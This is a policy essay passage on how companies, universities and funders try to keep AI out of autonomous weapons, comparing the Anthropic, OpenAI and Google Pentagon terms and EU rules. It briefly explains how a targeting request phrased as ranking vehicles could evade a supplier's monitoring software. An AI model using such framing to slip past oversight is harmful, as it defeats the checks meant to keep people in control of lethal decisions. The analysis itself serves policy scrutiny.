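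By September, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Anthropic kept its promise, and says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. But it also said, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, that the two exceptions had never affected a government mission. If so, the exceptions had not hindered the military, but they had not yet prevented any military use of its models either.

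### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines and claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work. Google's agreement followed in April. The three sets of terms differ in wording and in what each company can do about a breach.

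| | Anthropic's rejected terms | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The system will not "independently direct" them where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Can the company see a breach? | No | Partly, through its own cloud and monitoring software | Not disclosed |
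| Can it act on one? | Only through the contract | It controls its safeguards and can end the contract | It has no veto over lawful operations, and must help adjust safety settings on request |

OpenAI's contract wording is weaker than its red line. The contract's ban on the model independently directing autonomous weapons applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the ban may rarely apply. OpenAI says later changes to the rules won't matter because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, but that gives little protection if today's policy already permits the weapon.

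The company relies more on its technical limits. It runs the models on its own cloud, keeps control of the safety software and has security-cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't provide. The argument is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, but much less so for a connected one. Choosing a building from satellite images doesn't require a fast connection, so a model in a distant data centre could do it and send the coordinates to a missile battery.

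OpenAI's monitoring software might flag a request to choose targets for an attack. A request to rank twelve vehicles by how closely they resemble a radar truck would be harder to flag, because it could come from an analyst with hours to review the results or from a program that passes the top result to a launcher. The human decision takes place outside the model, where the company can't see it.

One of the Pentagon contract documents that Biddle obtained calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the clause and that the signed contract doesn't include it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whichever version is final, the clause shows that the Pentagon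 wanted a model that rarely refuses requests.

Google's wording is broader in that it expressly includes "target selection". But "should not" is weaker than "will not", and the contract leaves "appropriate" undefined. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who objected that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". According to ClearanceJobs, Google told Reuters that giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security.

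OpenAI claims to have more control over a model in use than Anthropic ever had, yet Anthropic was the one the Pentagon accused of being able to switch its model off. Such control sets the interests of a supplier's staff against those of a commander. A supplier that can stop a forbidden use can probably stop a lawful one as well, so the commander sees a weakness in the same limit that reassures the staff. Removing the limit's technical force would address the commander's worry but leave the staff with little protection against forbidden uses.

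By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified systems. Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the guardrails in them. Engineers at most of these companies are therefore relying on terms that the public, and probably many of the engineers themselves, can't read.

### Universities and public money

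Many German universities have a *Zivilklausel*, or civil clause, which commits them to research for peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen adopted one of the first in 1986, and some 70 universities and colleges have followed. A civil clause excludes both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so the university doesn't have to predict whether a human approval step will last.

A German university with a clause against military research has to judge what counts as military research. The clause can stop a professor from signing a contract with a missile maker, but the company can still download the professor's published program for finding vehicles in photographs. The German constitution also protects freedom of research, which makes it hard for a university to punish someone who ignores the clause.

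Governments can also abolish civil clauses. In 2024 Bavaria banned them at its state universities and required those universities to work with the German armed forces if the state government finds this necessary for national security. Supporters of the ban argue that a country threatened by Russia needs its best laboratories to contribute to defence. That is a serious reason, but under the ban a Bavarian researcher who chose a university for its civil clause no longer has that protection.

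The European Union has been moving the same way. Its main research programme for 2021 to 2027, Horizon Europe, was set up to focus exclusively on civil applications. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed letting part of it support start-ups that develop dual-use and defence technology. In July it proposed a successor programme for 2028 to 2034, with a budget of about €175 billion, that could fund research with both civilian and military uses. University groups that depend on European grants could then no longer rely on the funder to keep civilian and military work apart.

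The separate European Defence Fund cannot fund lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. It is one of the few public funders to make human control a condition of funding, and an applicant who ignores the condition can lose the grant.

The rule has two large gaps. It requires only that control be possible, so a drone with both a manual and an automatic mode would seem to qualify, even if its users always chose the automatic one. It also covers only strikes against humans, which may leave out a weapon that targets vehicles with people inside. Europe's general law on AI doesn't fill these gaps because, as Constantin notes, it excludes defence entirely.

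### Where demand is heading

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Its planners aim to have it partly working by 1 October 2027 and to propose a commander by 7 January. An internal memorandum dated 30 November gives the command the mission of quickly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and winning "the cost exchange", which roughly means destroying expensive things with cheap ones (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

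"Unmanned" means only that nobody is on board. A person can still approve every strike by an uncrewed aircraft, so the name doesn't prove that the Pentagon intends to remove people from decisions to attack. A new combatant command also needs authority from Congress, although, according to the memorandum, the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress is slow.

Large numbers of cheap drones would make it harder for a human to review each attack carefully. Suppose each drone finds one possible target every ten minutes. An operator with five drones has two minutes for each decision, but an operator with 50 has 12 seconds. The command could hire ten times as many operators, but it would lose much of the saving. It could also accept hurried approvals or let the drones attack without approval. A supplier that signs a contract today for a drone with one attentive operator should expect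 its customer to ask for less human control within a few years.

### How the safeguards compare

Suppliers can also restrict use through licences, but these have a poor record once other people have the technology. Meta's licence for Llama, a language model that anyone could download, used to forbid military use. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, published a paper on a military intelligence tool they had built from Llama. Meta could object but couldn't take the model back. Later that year, Meta allowed American defence agencies to use Llama.

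Export licences have more force because governments enforce them with fines and prison sentences, but restricted goods still get through. Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia processor in Russia's V2U drone, despite American restrictions on selling such chips to Russia. Export rules also generally exempt published research. Export officials check who is buying and for what purpose, but not whether the buyer's officers will look at the video before approving a strike.

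| Safeguard | What it can detect | Who enforces it | How it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Nothing by themselves; the supplier needs a way to see the use | The supplier, by ending the contract or suing | Anthropic's held until the customer demanded their removal, then cost it the customer |
| Technical limits | Suspicious requests, and use outside the supplier's cloud | The supplier, while it runs the software | OpenAI's have no public test yet; the Pentagon treats a supplier's control as a risk |
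| Review boards | The stated purpose of a project before it begins | The employer or funder | Google left the swarm contest after a review, but took on other classified work |
| Licences | The buyer and declared use of an export; almost nothing about downloaded software | Governments for exports; the owner for software | Meta's failed to stop military use; export rules slow sales but leak |
| Refusal | Needs no detection if the supplier never hands the work over | The supplier or its staff | Google left Maven, and others continued it |

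Refusal is the most dependable way for people to keep their own work out of a weapon, but it isn't a dependable way to stop the weapon from being built. Refusing is also easier before the work is delivered, when a company can still decline to renew a contract, as Google could. A university can't take back a theorem it has already published.

A supplier can't tell from any of these safeguards whether the person approving a strike can really refuse it. A contract could require the customer to report each month the number of targets the software proposed, the number officers rejected, and the typical review time. The report wouldn't have to name targets or places. If the military still considered the figures too sensitive for a company, an inspector with a security clearance could read them and tell the supplier only whether they met the agreed minimum.

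The customer could still send false figures or cancel the contract. But an engineer would at least learn that reviews had fallen from five minutes to 12 seconds while the contract could still be ended.
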